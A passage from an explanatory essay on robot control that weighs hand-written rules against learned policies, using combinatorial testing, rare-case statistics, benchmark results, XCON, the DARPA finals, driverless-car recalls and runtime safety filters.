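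Eight tests are enough to cover every pair among 20 conditions. In the first test, all the conditions are absent. Each condition is then present in exactly four of the other seven tests, and the engineer chooses a different set of four for each condition. There are 35 such sets, enough for all 20 conditions. Any two sets overlap, because four plus four is more than seven, so each pair of conditions occurs together at least once. Because the sets are different but equal in size, each condition also occurs without the other. The reduction in tests is larger when each factor has more than two possible values. According to *Combinatorial Testing*, 20 factors with five values each have more than 95 trillion combinations, but 45 tests can cover every pair of values.

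Whether testing pairs is enough depends on how many conditions it takes to cause a failure. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) compared failure records from several kinds of software. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, 109 had enough detail to analyse. Testing every pair of settings would have revealed 97 per cent of those faults, and the most complex one needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of the failures, and none needed more than six. Testing pairs was less effective on the planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, where it revealed over 80 per cent of some types of bug but only about half of others. NIST therefore recommends covering combinations of four to six factors. NIST (2016) later reported that no failure found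 by its own or other researchers had involved more than six.

These studies looked at ordinary software, and Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for programs that run in real time or depend on the order of events. Robot controllers usually do both. The method also requires testers to divide continuous quantities into classes whose members all behave alike, but the boundary for one quantity can depend on the value of another. An object with a friction coefficient of 0.08 stays put on a 3.0° slope, like the gentler panel of the Go2's ramp, but slides down a 5.7° slope, like the steeper one, so the coefficient that counts as "slippery" depends on the slope. Small losses can also add up to a failure that the tests miss. If each of 20 conditions used up a tenth of a robot's spare torque, the robot would fail only when more than ten were present, and a test set designed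 for six-way combinations might never include that case.

Even a perfect test set would only show which combinations fail, and an engineer would still have to write the responses. That may not take a million rules. If the responses to the 20 conditions work well together, 20 rules cover every combination, and the engineer needs extra rules only where responses clash. If one in ten pairs clashed, the engineer would need 19 more rules. If one in ten groups of three also needed its own rule, that would add another 114.

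Rules written for separate edge cases sometimes conflict. In the small inspection program described earlier, one rule makes the robot stand still when a person is within a metre, and another makes it back off a ramp after repeated slips. If the robot starts to slide while someone is standing just below it, neither rule is clearly right, and the correct response may depend on which way the person can move. The argument from combinations is therefore strongest when separate fixes often interfere with each other, and the number of possible settings does not show how often they do.

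### What happens when two changes come together

Two benchmarks tested whether policies that cope with changes separately also cope with them together. The policies were learned, so the results don't directly compare learning with hand-coding.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested five policies on 20 combinations of changes. The table shows six of them for the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$. The "expected" column multiplies the two separate success rates, which is roughly what would happen if the changes caused failures independently:

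| Changes | Success with each alone | Expected together | Actual together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object size; table texture | 80.8%, 94.2% | 76% | 80.8% |
| Image faults; reworded instruction | 91.7%, 93.3% | 86% | 86.3% |
| Tighter or shifted opening; object colour | 70.0%, 92.5% | 65% | 12.5% |
| Container moves; object drops | 76.9%, 65.3% | 50% | 22.9% |
| Object drops; reworded instruction | 65.3%, 94.2% | 62% | 17.5% |
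| Container blocked; robot's joints displaced | 19.8%, 78.3% | 16% | 73.8% |

The drop to 12.5 per cent is the paper's main evidence that robustness to separate changes does not carry over to combinations, but it may be partly an artefact. The benchmark has eight test tasks, so a policy that always succeeded at one and always failed at the other seven would score exactly 12.5 per cent. All five policies scored between 9 and 13 per cent on every combination that included the changed opening, although they scored between 69.6 and 87.5 per cent with that change alone. Such different policies would be unlikely to fail at nearly the same rate by chance. The combined versions of most tasks may have been impossible or wrongly set up, but the paper does not report the scores for individual tasks that could settle this.

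Human reviewers checked 335 test cases, one fewer than the 336 produced by applying 42 single changes to each of eight tasks. Single changes alone could account for that count, so the reviewers may not have checked combinations. The last row of the table also looks wrong. All five policies did far better when the container was blocked and the robot's joints moved than when only the container was blocked, and an extra disturbance should not make a task so much easier.

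The results with dropped objects are harder to judge because the drop may have been harder to recover from in the combined tests. A robot may really struggle when both the object and its destination have moved. But rewording the instruction did almost no harm by itself and should not make a dropped object much harder to pick up. Yet another policy, FastWAM, succeeded in 38.2 per cent of attempts after a drop and in none when the instruction was also reworded. In the two combinations with no sign of a problem, $\pi_{0.5}$ did about as well as independent failures would predict.

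Chen and colleagues tested combined changes on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and Pusher, a simulated arm, basing the settings on two earlier robotics projects. Within the same Hopper episode, they altered friction, mass and motor strength, added noise to the commands, introduced a delay of one or two control steps and occasionally pushed the robot with a force of 119 newtons. On both robots, the two strongest algorithms scored less than half as much as normal, and less than under any single kind of change.

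This does not show that the changes made each other's effects worse. Delay alone had already removed about two-thirds of Hopper's score, so a combined score below half was to be expected. The settings for Pusher were also extreme: the masses of the arm's parts ranged from 3 per cent of normal to 32 times normal. Both benchmarks show that policies can do badly when several conditions change at once, but neither gives good evidence that combined changes are much worse than the separate changes would suggest.

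### Rare situations

Engineers cannot count the situations they have never seen, but they can estimate how often new ones will turn up. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, does this by counting the kinds of situation that have occurred exactly once. If $N$ observations include $N_1$ such kinds, the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is about

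$$\frac{N_1}{N}$$

Suppose a fleet of robots has called for help 10,000 times, and 300 kinds of problem have each come up only once. About 3 per cent of future calls will then involve a kind of problem the engineers have not seen before.

To see why this works, take a kind of situation with probability $p_i$. It appears exactly once in $N$ observations with probability $Np_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}$. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by $N$ gives

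$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_1]}{N} = \sum_i p_i\,(1-p_i)^{N-1}$$

The right-hand side is the probability that an observation is of a kind not seen in the $N-1$ observations before it. When $N$ is large, adding or removing one observation barely changes this probability. The estimate assumes that the robot's surroundings stay the same, so it would not hold if the robot moved to a new site.

How many rules the engineers would need depends on how quickly situations become rarer. Suppose the $r$-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/r^s$, and the engineers write one rule for each kind, starting with the most common. A larger $s$ means that the rare kinds make up less of the total:

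| Value of $s$ | Rules needed to leave 10% uncovered | 1% uncovered | 0.1% uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 61 | 608 |
| 1.5 | 59 | about 5,900 | about 586,000 |
| 1.2 | about 57,000 | about 5.7 billion | about 570 trillion |

With $s = 2$, cutting the uncovered share to a tenth takes about ten times as many rules. With $s = 1.2$, it takes 100,000 times as many. These values of $s$ are illustrative and do not come from records of robots or vehicles. The statement "there will always be rare cases" can therefore be true whether a small team could finish the list in a month or nobody could ever write it.

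The result also depends on what counts as one kind of case. A pallet, a chair and a sleeping dog may all block an aisle, and a single rule that sends the robot around any obstacle covers all three. Rules that depend on identifying the obstacle would have to cover each one separately. More general rules therefore reduce the number of kinds to cover.

### Exceptions that nobody can finish listing

A common situation can have rare exceptions too. A person with a rowboat can usually cross a river, but not if the oars are missing or do not fit, or if the hull leaks. Anyone can think of another exception that this list leaves out. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called this the qualification problem.

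A rule such as "if the gripper holds the cup, lift it" has the same weakness. The cup may be glued to the table, full of hot soup or attached to someone's hand. *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) gives other surprises that force a robot to change its plan, such as a stuck bolt, a rotten piece of produce or a child darting into the kitchen.

This makes a complete list impossible, but a program does not need one to act. In *Circumscription*, McCarthy (1980) proposed a formal way for a program to assume that the facts it knows are all the relevant ones. The result is a conjecture that the program can withdraw when it learns something new. The program can carry out its plan at once or look for more facts first. For example, an engineer might let the robot lift the cup by default and stop if the force on its wrist is much higher than expected. That check covers both the glue and the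 hand without the code listing either.

A default with a general check doesn't cover a cup full of soup, because a full cup may weigh no more than a heavy empty one. Such a check works only when the unexpected condition affects something the robot measures before any harm is done. A robot that finds a bolt is stuck by turning it gently can try something else, but if it detects a child only by hitting the child, the check comes too late to prevent harm.

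### Recognising the situation

A robot can follow a rule for wet floors only if it can detect them. Water may look like polish on camera, and a foot sensor can usually detect a slippery patch only after the foot has touched it. Newman says that picking out an object in a crowded scene and working out where a robot can safely put its feet are still unsolved problems. He also describes a nursing-home resident who walks with a hitch. A care robot would have to determine whether the hitch is normal for that person or a sign that they are about to stumble.

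Recognition errors build up when a program relies on many conditions. If each of 20 detectors is right 98 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all 20 will be right only 67 per cent of the time. The other 33 per cent of the time, the program will respond to the wrong combination of conditions, although many of these mistakes will be harmless.

Recognition also matters because the same response can help in one situation and do harm in another. In a separate experiment with changes during a task, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* replaced a policy's normal behaviour with simple recovery actions. One of these replayed the movements from an undisturbed run, regardless of what the camera showed. These are the success rates for $\pi_{0.5}$:

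| What changed during the task | Policy carries on | Robot replays recorded movements |
|---|---|---|
| Camera moved | 16.3% | 98.8% |
| Camera cut out | 65.8% | 99.4% |
| Lighting changed | 92.1% | 98.8% |
| Target object moved | 50.4% | 0% |
| Robot dropped the object | 65.3% | 0% |

Replaying the movements works when only the images have changed, because the object is still where it was in the undisturbed run. It fails completely when the object has moved. A very short rule could choose the better column in each case if the robot could tell a moved camera from a moved object, but both make the object appear in a different part of the image. The robot could compare the object with the table around it, since a moved camera shifts both, but that requires reliable vision.

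Engineers often use a trained neural network for such detection. A program with readable rules may then still fail under unfamiliar lighting because its detector fails. Hand-coding here moves part of the learning problem into the detector. This can still be useful because engineers can test a detector for one condition more easily than a policy that controls the whole robot.

### Writing the response

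Even when a robot recognises the situation, an engineer who can recognise a good recovery may not know what to write. To carry out an instruction such as "shorten the stride after a slip", the Go2 needs twelve target joint angles fifty times a second, or 600 numbers every second. The right numbers depend on the robot's speed, its lean, and which feet are on the ground.

Newman writes that a capable robot would have to plan movements such as folding a shirt, flipping an omelette and tightening a bolt in a cramped space. Soft materials are especially hard to handle because they can shift suddenly, and the robot must react instantly. An engineer can describe the finished fold, but the movements that produce it depend on how the cloth hangs at each moment.

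Even obvious corrections, such as making a robot check its camera more often when something moves during a task, can turn out to be wrong. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested this one on five policies that normally carry out several planned actions before looking again. Across five kinds of disturbance, average success was 21.6 per cent when the robot completed the whole plan before looking, 24.1 per cent when it looked halfway through, and 19.2 per cent when it looked after an eighth of the plan. Some policies did better with frequent checks, and others did worse.

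Another recovery action, pausing, appeared to work much better, raising average success by 19 to 28 percentage points for four of the five policies. However, the pause trials may have removed or weakened the disturbance, because $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 93.8 per cent of attempts when it paused after the target moved, compared with 73.3 per cent when the target was in a new place from the start. Pausing lowered average success by 15.7 points for the fifth policy, OpenVLA-OFT, so even a brief pause was not a safe correction for every system.

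Engineers can sometimes state the right response, though. The motor controller described earlier uses one line of code to calculate a torque for every possible joint angle and speed, and engineers only have to choose two numbers, $K_p$ and $K_d$. A short formula can give good corrections when the physics is simple and the robot can measure the relevant quantities. Finding one is much harder for cloth, food or cluttered contact, where no short equation describes what will happen next.

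### When training misses the same cases

Learned policies can also miss rare cases, so difficulty with rules is not by itself a reason to prefer learning. If no robot in a fleet has ever met a child running into the kitchen, the training recordings will not contain one. A simulator will include the child only if a designer adds one or provides the parts from which a search program could create the scene. Hand-coding has an advantage here, because an engineer can write a rule without collecting examples, even for a danger that has never occurred.

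Learning therefore handles rare cases better than hand-written rules only if a policy generalises further beyond its training examples than a rule does beyond the cases its author had in mind. The evidence on this is mixed. In the *LIBERO-Pro2.0* transfer test, $\pi_{0.5}$ got round obstacles on new tasks almost every time after extra demonstrations, without a hand-written rule, but the demonstrations helped much less with camera changes. Humanoid's bottle-handling robot also improved more with cans than with soft bags.

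Rules can generalise as well, especially when they use a measured quantity instead of a named cause. A rule that responds to a sliding foot covers water, oil, ice and wet leaves. For an object at rest on a slope, a single inequality covers every combination of surface and angle:

$$\mu > \tan\theta$$

Here $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $\theta$ is the angle of the slope. If the inequality holds, the object stays put. A walking robot needs more grip than this because its feet also push sideways, but the engineer can add that force to the calculation without listing individual floors. Such a rule can also hold far outside the conditions its author tested. There is no similar assurance that a network trained on friction coefficients from 0.2 to 1.2 will work at 0.05.

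A program can also end with a general fallback, such as stopping and calling an operator. Suppose 100 of 10,000 situations are new. A rule-based robot that recognised them all would stop 100 times. Suppose a learned policy handled 60 of them correctly, failed harmlessly in 30 and caused damage in 10. If a stop and a harmless failure each count as one unit of loss, the rules would lose 100 units and the policy would lose 30 plus ten times the loss from an accident. The policy would be the better choice only if the loss from an accident were less than seven units. That may well be true for a robot that sorts plastic bricks, but not for one that lifts patients. The comparison assumes that the rule-based robot can recognise every new situation, which may be its hardest task.

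Engineers can shorten the list by narrowing the operating domain, the stated conditions in which a robot is allowed to work. Each on-off condition they exclude halves the number of combinations. Ruling out eight of the 20 conditions leaves 4,096 combinations instead of more than a million, and may also remove many of the rare cases. A warehouse can do this by keeping people out of the robot's aisles and closing any aisle while its floor is wet.

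The robot then does less, and somebody has to enforce the limits. If a pipe leaks overnight in an aisle that should be dry, either the robot has to detect the water or an employee has to find it first. A private home is harder to restrict because the people who live there will not keep the floor clear or stay out of the kitchen for the robot.

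## What hand-written robot software has achieved and where it has failed

Factories restrict their robots' surroundings in ways that a household would not accept. On a car assembly line, clamps hold each panel in the same place, and a welding arm moves through positions that an engineer has stored, repeating each one to within a fraction of a millimetre. A fence keeps people out, and opening its gate stops the arm. If the plant builds two models, a sensor identifies the car and the program picks the matching movements.

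The code needs few exceptions because the clamps and the fence remove most of the variation. If a panel arrives bent, the robot can stop and wait for a technician. But a new car model needs new clamps and new stored movements. Engineers can't use clamps and fences to control the ground under a walking robot, so they had to find another way to avoid writing a rule for every situation.

### Equations in place of a list

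Many hand-written walking controllers use model predictive control, or MPC. The controller repeats four steps, often many times a second:

1. Estimate the robot's current state, such as its position, speed and lean.
2. Use equations of motion to predict what a sequence of commands would do over the next second or so.
3. Search for the sequence with the lowest total cost that stays within limits on friction, torque and joint angles.
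4. Carry out only the first command, then start again from the new state.

If $x_k$ is the predicted state after $k$ steps and $u_k$ the command at that step, the search solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_k,u_k) + V(x_N) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k)$$

and the limits. Here $f$ is the model of the physics, $\ell$ is the cost of each step, $N$ is the number of steps considered, and $V$ estimates the cost of everything after that.

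For example, the lean of the one-metre stick described earlier grows by about 6.5 per cent every 20 milliseconds. Suppose a controller sends a command at each interval, and each command can move the top back by at most 5 millimetres. The controller looks one interval ahead and minimises the square of the remaining error plus a tenth of the square of the correction. It corrects an error of 4 millimetres by 3.9. For an error of 10 millimetres, the best correction would be 9.7, which is over the limit, so it applies 5 and continues with the next command. Above 77 millimetres, the lean grows by more than 5 millimetres per interval, so no permitted correction can bring it back. A controller that looks further ahead can predict this and act sooner, for instance by having a robot take a step.

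An engineer wrote the equation, the cost function and the limit by hand. Those few lines cover every lean within range, so the engineer did not need separate lines for leans of 4 and 10 millimetres.

*No Falls, No Resets* (Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, 2015) describes a walking controller of this type for Atlas, a humanoid built by Boston Dynamics. Given a list of footsteps, the controller treated the robot as a single moving mass and planned that mass's path over the next two steps, replanning during every step. A second optimisation turned the plan into commands for all the joints. The software also estimated and compensated for any sideways or forward force that its model did not account for, so the robot could drag a cable or push through a sprung door without a special rule for either. The talk abstract *Momentum-based whole-body control framework* describes another Atlas controller,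 built around one optimisation problem, that its developers were also adapting to NASA's Valkyrie humanoid.

Some cases remain even in this approach. When a foot lands or a hand touches a wall, the forces available to the robot change, and so does the optimisation problem. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* (Atkeson, Babu and colleagues) reports that these switches made the robot's commands jump, which could shake the robot. The team solved this by always including every possible contact and fading each one in or out over a short period. To get the robot out of a car, however, engineers still divided the movement by hand into phases with different contacts.

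### Model-based control against learned policies

A model-based controller depends on its model, and two experiments described earlier show how much this matters under disturbance. In one of them, the A1's MPC controller failed on uneven foam, where Kumar and colleagues' adaptive policy succeeded. That experiment compared one learned system with one commercial controller, and an MPC controller tuned for soft ground might have narrowed the gap.

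Levy and colleagues got a different result on a Teflon ramp. Their Go2 planned its actions much as MPC does, but a neural network made the predictions instead of hand-written equations. Planning failed every time with a wrong model and nearly always succeeded once real data had corrected the model. Further reinforcement learning on the same amount of data, however, made the copied policy worse.

A correct equation can therefore replace a long list of rules for walking, but it does not settle what happens when the facts keep changing.

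### XCON and the cost of upkeep

XCON was not a robot. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, used the program to check customers' orders and work out where each part should go in the computer's cabinets. It did this with explicit if-then rules, and published accounts follow the size of its rule list:

| Stage | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| First delivery, 1980 | about 750 |
| When Digital's own staff took over maintenance | about 1,000 |
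| About four years after delivery | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |
| Largest reported size | 17,500 |

The first three figures come from *R1 And Beyond*, an account by Polit, a Digital employee. It describes XCON as an integral part of manufacturing that succeeded where many earlier attempts at automation had failed. By 1986, XCON had processed about 80,000 orders.

XCON was hard to keep up to date. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that it still performed satisfactorily at 6,200 rules, but that about half of them changed every year and the program was becoming harder to change. That is about 12 rule changes every working day. By then Digital was rewriting XCON in a new rule language designed to make maintenance easier.

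Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of a system like XCON. The first Digital group to take on XCON's maintenance consisted mostly of engineers with no AI background, and needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon University, where XCON began. The group later had no time to maintain a second, related program. Digital responded by training people through 14 weeks of classes and then a nine-month apprenticeship.

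Even so, the number of rules grew much more slowly than the number of parts they covered. *How Rule-Based Systems Impact Product Complexity* (Gembarski and Lachmayer, 2017), the source of the 17,500-rule figure, reports that XCON began with about 770 rules for some 300 components and eventually covered more than 31,000 components. The ratio fell from more than two rules per component to about one rule for every two components. Many rules must have covered whole groups of parts, so XCON gives little support to the idea that every new item needs its own exception.

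Its history suggests that the rate at which rules change matters as much as the number of rules. If half of a 750-rule list changes each year, engineers must revise 375 rules. If 2 per cent of a 17,500-rule list changes each year, they must revise only 350, though checking each revision for side effects may take longer.

AT&T tried to make each change easier. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes PROSE, a program for ordering telephone equipment, some of which changed almost as quickly as Digital's computers. Engineers described the products and their constraints, and the software worked out the consequences and flagged many contradictions. For example, two kinds of circuit pack shared seven slots on one equipment shelf. A single line limited the number of one kind to seven minus the number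 of the other. If each number can range from 0 to 7, that line allows the 36 combinations that fit and rules out the 28 that do not.

PROSE still used rules, and someone still had to learn about each new product in time. But Wright and colleagues say that it could send a valid order to the factory at the push of a button, whereas writing specifications by hand for its first product had generally taken 7 to 14 days.

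Robots also work among things that change, such as packaging, shelf layouts and staff routines. But XCON's rate of change of 50 per cent a year does not apply to all robot software. When a warehouse changes its boxes, the code that recognises them may need to change, but a balance equation stays the same.

### Why robots fell at the DARPA finals

The DARPA Robotics Challenge tested mostly hand-written robot software in an unfamiliar place. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the finals in June 2015. According to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*, 23 teams each had an hour to finish eight tasks, with communications deliberately degraded for much of that time. The tasks included driving a car, opening a door and using a drill. Remote operators supervised the robots and could take over at several levels, from choosing a task to moving a single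 joint.

The results were more mixed than suggested by the videos of falling robots, which drew over a million views. Nineteen teams scored points, and ten scored more than half of the points available. At the 2013 trials, which were easier, only three of 16 teams had scored more than half.

Atkeson and colleagues collected voluntary reports from the teams and compared them with video. They found that operator errors were the biggest threat to the robots' stability and performance. Each of the top six teams had a major operator error that led to a fall, a failed task, a long delay or a reset, in which people physically help the robot. Although the operators were working quickly, the robots moved slowly, and the researchers found no evidence that any robot fell because it moved too fast.

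Coding errors also caused falls and poor performance for three teams that used Atlas robots: IHMC, a Florida research institute; MIT; and WPI-CMU, the joint team of Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon that wrote both papers. All three had practised the tasks in simulation and on replica courses without finding the bugs. IHMC had taken particular care over software engineering, yet an undetected bug contributed to its robot's fall on the stairs on the first day. A single fall can have several causes, so the categories overlap.

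Small differences from practice also caused trouble. The Japanese team AIST-NEDO misjudged the ground level by 4 centimetres, and its robot fell as it came off the rough terrain. A slightly longer drill bit caused problems for KAIST, the South Korean team that won. WPI-CMU had to change settings that had long been stable, perhaps because the robot was running on a battery for the first time. These failures resemble the reality gap, though nobody had trained the software in a simulator.

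Falls were more serious because the robots lacked recovery behaviour. Most of the humanoids fell, and no two-legged walking robot that fell got up again. In a contaminated building, a fall would probably have ended the mission. Teams had also left out simple ways to avoid falling. No robot held the stair rail or put a hand on the wall for support on rough ground. IHMC had a practical reason, because faulty wrist sensors made it hard for its Atlas to control how firmly it gripped.

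### How one team avoided falling

WPI-CMU was the only team to attempt every task, score points, and finish both days without a fall or a reset. It earned 14 of 16 points. Much of its safety came from one general check. The software calculated where the robot would need support on the ground to come to rest, a position called the capture point, and then adjusted it for outside forces:

$$\text{corrected capture point} = c + \dot c\,\sqrt{\frac{z}{g}} + \frac{F z}{m g}$$

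Here $c$ is the horizontal position of the robot's centre of mass, $\dot c$ its speed, $z$ its height, $m$ the robot's mass, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $F$ the estimated outside force. If the result came too close to the edge of the area supported by the feet, the software stopped the current movement and kept the robot balanced until an operator could help.

For a 150-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 1 metre above the ground, drifting forward at 0.2 metres a second moves the point forward by 6.4 centimetres, and a forward push of 80 newtons moves it by 5.4 centimetres. If the safe area ends 10 centimetres ahead of the centre of mass, neither would trigger a stop alone, but both together would, without anyone having to write a rule for the combination.

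The check also worked for very different causes. In rehearsal, the robot's head guard caught on a door frame, and the software kept both feet on the ground. During the second run of the finals, the robot's right forearm failed, wedging the drill into the wall and pushing the robot backwards. The software froze the movement, and the operator rescued the robot. According to Atkeson and colleagues, this warning system prevented two falls at the finals.

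The robot still depended on its operators. On the first day, it put a foot down across two cinder blocks, and the operators, not the software, noticed the bad step and worked out how to recover. The robot also walked slowly for safety. It took 40-centimetre steps lasting four seconds each, slow enough to pause at any point, and finished its first run with only about 30 seconds left in the hour. Walking at that pace would be of little use in many jobs.

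The team doubted that more simulation or repeated testing of old features would have substantially reduced its bugs, but thought more time on its replica course and with the real robot would have helped. It also judged that none of the robots could have coped with a real disaster site such as the Fukushima nuclear plant. Walking robots have improved greatly since 2015, so the finals are better evidence of why the robots failed than of what robots can do now.

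### Exceptions on public roads

A robot at the finals could stop and wait for its operator, but a driverless car has to deal with traffic while it waits. A fleet of driverless cars also meets far more unusual situations than robots do in a two-day contest. Waymo's robotaxis are the best-documented case. Their history shows how long exceptions keep appearing, but these can't be attributed to hand-coding alone because the driving software relies heavily on trained neural networks.

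Waymo took more than two years to work through one exception: chains, gates and similar barriers. Its cars collided with them 16 times between 2022 and 2024, injuring no one. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in May 2024. Waymo released improved software that November, and in May 2025 it formally recalled 1,212 cars that had run the older version, though a software recall like this doesn't require the cars to visit a garage. NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025.

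Other recalls followed crashes in different situations. In December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle across two lanes, and the software mispredicted where the pickup would go. In May 2024, a Waymo car hit a telephone pole in a Phoenix alley. Waymo updated the whole fleet after each incident.

Errors around stopped school buses were harder to fix. Everyone knew that drivers must stop when a bus shows its flashing red lights and stop sign, but it was difficult to make the car apply this rule every time. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a bus that was letting children off. The company said that the car had approached from an angle where it could not see the lights or the sign. Waymo updated its software that autumn and recalled about 3,000 cars in December. But the school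 district in Austin, Texas, which had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, reported more after the software change. In January 2026, the US National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation into the Austin cases.

Tesla has tried to remove most of the hand-written rules. It said version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which reached customers widely in 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of explicit code for city driving with a single neural network trained on millions of video clips. The customer version still required a driver to supervise it.

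The change did not end problems with ordinary traffic rules. In February 2023, before version 12, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because the software could, for example, roll through stop signs or drive straight on from a turn-only lane. In October 2025, the regulator opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations, including running red lights and driving into oncoming lanes. These numbers are not enough to determine which version was safer, because the fleet, the roads and the amount of use all changed. A fair comparison would require both versions to drive comparable routes under the same supervision.

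### When hand-written code works

The factory succeeded more because it controlled the robots' surroundings than because its code was good. The same welding program would fail at once if panels arrived in random positions. XCON's engineers had no such control over Digital's product range, so they had to update the program whenever the range changed.

Where people cannot control the surroundings, hand-written software has done best when a few measurable quantities determine the right response. For example, how a robot should keep its balance after a push depends on position, speed and force, whatever caused the push. Such measurements are not enough for a self-driving car near a school bus, because the car can measure its own speed and distance perfectly and still miss a stop sign hidden by the angle of the bus.

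A safe way to stop also makes an incomplete program much more useful. A welding arm can stop almost at any time, and WPI-CMU made its walking robot slow enough to do the same. Stopping is less reliably safe on a road, where a car that halts for an unfamiliar object may block an ambulance or be hit from behind. Even when stopping is safe, someone has to help the robot afterward. A robot that does 1,000 jobs a day and stops once in 500 needs help twice a day, so one technician can look after dozens of them. If it stops once in ten jobs, it needs help 100 times a day, and the owner may reasonably decide to have a person do the work instead.

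## Coded safety limits and code written by AI models

WPI-CMU's balance check protected its robot at the DARPA finals without a separate rule for each cause of a fall. Engineers can put the same kind of check around a learned policy, so that the policy performs the task while a small hand-written program enforces safety limits. They can also have an AI model write code for the responses during the task, instead of writing it themselves beforehand.

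### A filter between the policy and the motors

A runtime safety filter repeats these steps in every control cycle:

1. The learned policy proposes an action.
2. A checker uses a model of the robot to predict the state that the action would lead to.
3. The checker tests whether that state belongs to a safe set, meaning the states from which a simple fallback, such as full braking, can still prevent harm.
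4. If it does, the filter sends the action to the motors. If it does not, the filter sends the fallback, or the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed.

A robot that starts in the safe set stays there as long as the model is accurate, because every cycle either keeps the fallback available or uses it. The engineer does not need to know why the policy proposed a dangerous action.

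Suppose a wheeled robot is driving towards a wall at speed $v$ from a distance $d$, and its brakes can slow it by at most $a_{\max}$. It needs $v^2/(2a_{\max})$ metres to stop, so its margin is

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a_{\max}}$$

The robot can stop in time if $h$ is zero or more. The control barrier condition limits how fast this margin may shrink:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

The engineer chooses $\alpha$, a positive number. A large margin may shrink quickly, but a margin of zero may not shrink at all. If $u$ is the robot's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes, the margin changes at a rate of $-v - vu/a_{\max}$. Putting this into the condition gives a limit on the acceleration:

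$$u \le a_{\max}\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

With $a_{\max} = 2$ metres per second squared, $\alpha = 1$ per second and a speed of 2 metres a second, the limits are:

| Distance to the wall | Margin $h$ | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m | +2 m/s² |
| 3 m | 2 m | 0 |
| 2 m | 1 m | −1 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 | −2 m/s² (full braking) |

If the policy outputs an acceleration of 0.5 at 5 metres, the filter passes the command on. At 3 metres the filter holds the speed constant, and at 1 metre it brakes as hard as it can. It applies the same inequality whether the policy misinterpreted the lighting or learned bad behaviour from its reward.

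The guarantee depends on the numbers in the model. The filter counts a robot heading for the wall at 2 metres a second as just safe when it is one metre away. If a wet floor halves the braking, the robot needs 2 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 1.4 metres a second. The engineer could assume the weaker braking everywhere, but the robot would then have to drive about 30 per cent slower at any distance from a wall, even on a dry floor.

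Sensing matters just as much. A distance reading that is 100 milliseconds old puts the wall 20 centimetres further away than it is. The engineer can allow for this delay with a fixed extra margin, but a margin doesn't help when the sensor fails to detect a glass door. The formula also assumes the obstacle stays still. A person walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres a second covers more ground than the robot does in the second it takes to stop.

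Limits can also conflict. Braking hard enough to miss a person may tip over a robot carrying a tall load, so an engineer has to decide in advance which limit takes priority when no action satisfies both. A few limits produce far fewer of these conflicts than a long list of responses, but they work only for dangers that the robot can measure. Limits on distance, speed and force are much easier to write as inequalities than a rule such as "do not give a child anything sharp".

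### Simple fallbacks can disrupt a policy

A robot that stops safely usually still has a job to finish. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested three simple fallbacks under its 20 runtime shifts: pausing, replaying the movements from an undisturbed run, and returning the arm to its pose from before the disturbance. The table gives each policy's average success rate when it carried on as normal and with each fallback:

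| Policy | Carries on | Pauses | Replays movements | Returns the arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 73.8% | 92.7% | 49.7% | 74.5% |
| Cosmos Policy | 72.2% | 98.2% | 49.2% | 74.7% |
| FastWAM | 70.1% | 94.4% | 49.2% | 69.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 64.6% | 48.9% | 23.8% | 33.0% |
| Anchor-Align | 61.6% | 89.7% | 44.8% | 62.5% |

The detailed scores add to the earlier doubts about the gains from pausing. After a pause, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in exactly 93.1 per cent of attempts under ten different shifts, including a moved camera and a reworded instruction. Its normal rate was 93.3 per cent, so most of these disturbances had probably stopped affecting the task by the time the policy resumed. Waiting is a good response to a temporary fault, but these results provide little evidence about whether it helps with a lasting one.

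OpenVLA-OFT's loss is easier to interpret. When the instruction was reworded partway through, the policy succeeded in 95.4 per cent of attempts if it continued without pausing and 48.8 per cent if it paused. The new wording did almost no harm, so the pause must have caused nearly all of the loss. A safety filter also interrupts the policy, so engineers need to test the filter and the policy together.

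Returning the arm made little difference to four of the policies, probably because the changes around the arm were still there when they resumed. Replaying helped with camera faults but failed when objects moved. A robot therefore needs a way to choose a response that suits the disturbance.

### Writing the response during the task

In an agent-as-policy system, a general-purpose AI model makes that choice. It controls the robot by writing code or calling tools while the task is under way:

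1. Look at the camera images and the arm's position.
2. Write a short program or command, such as one that lowers the gripper over a cube.
3. Run it on the robot.
4. Compare the new images and readings with the expected result.
5. Keep the parts that worked, revise the rest and repeat.

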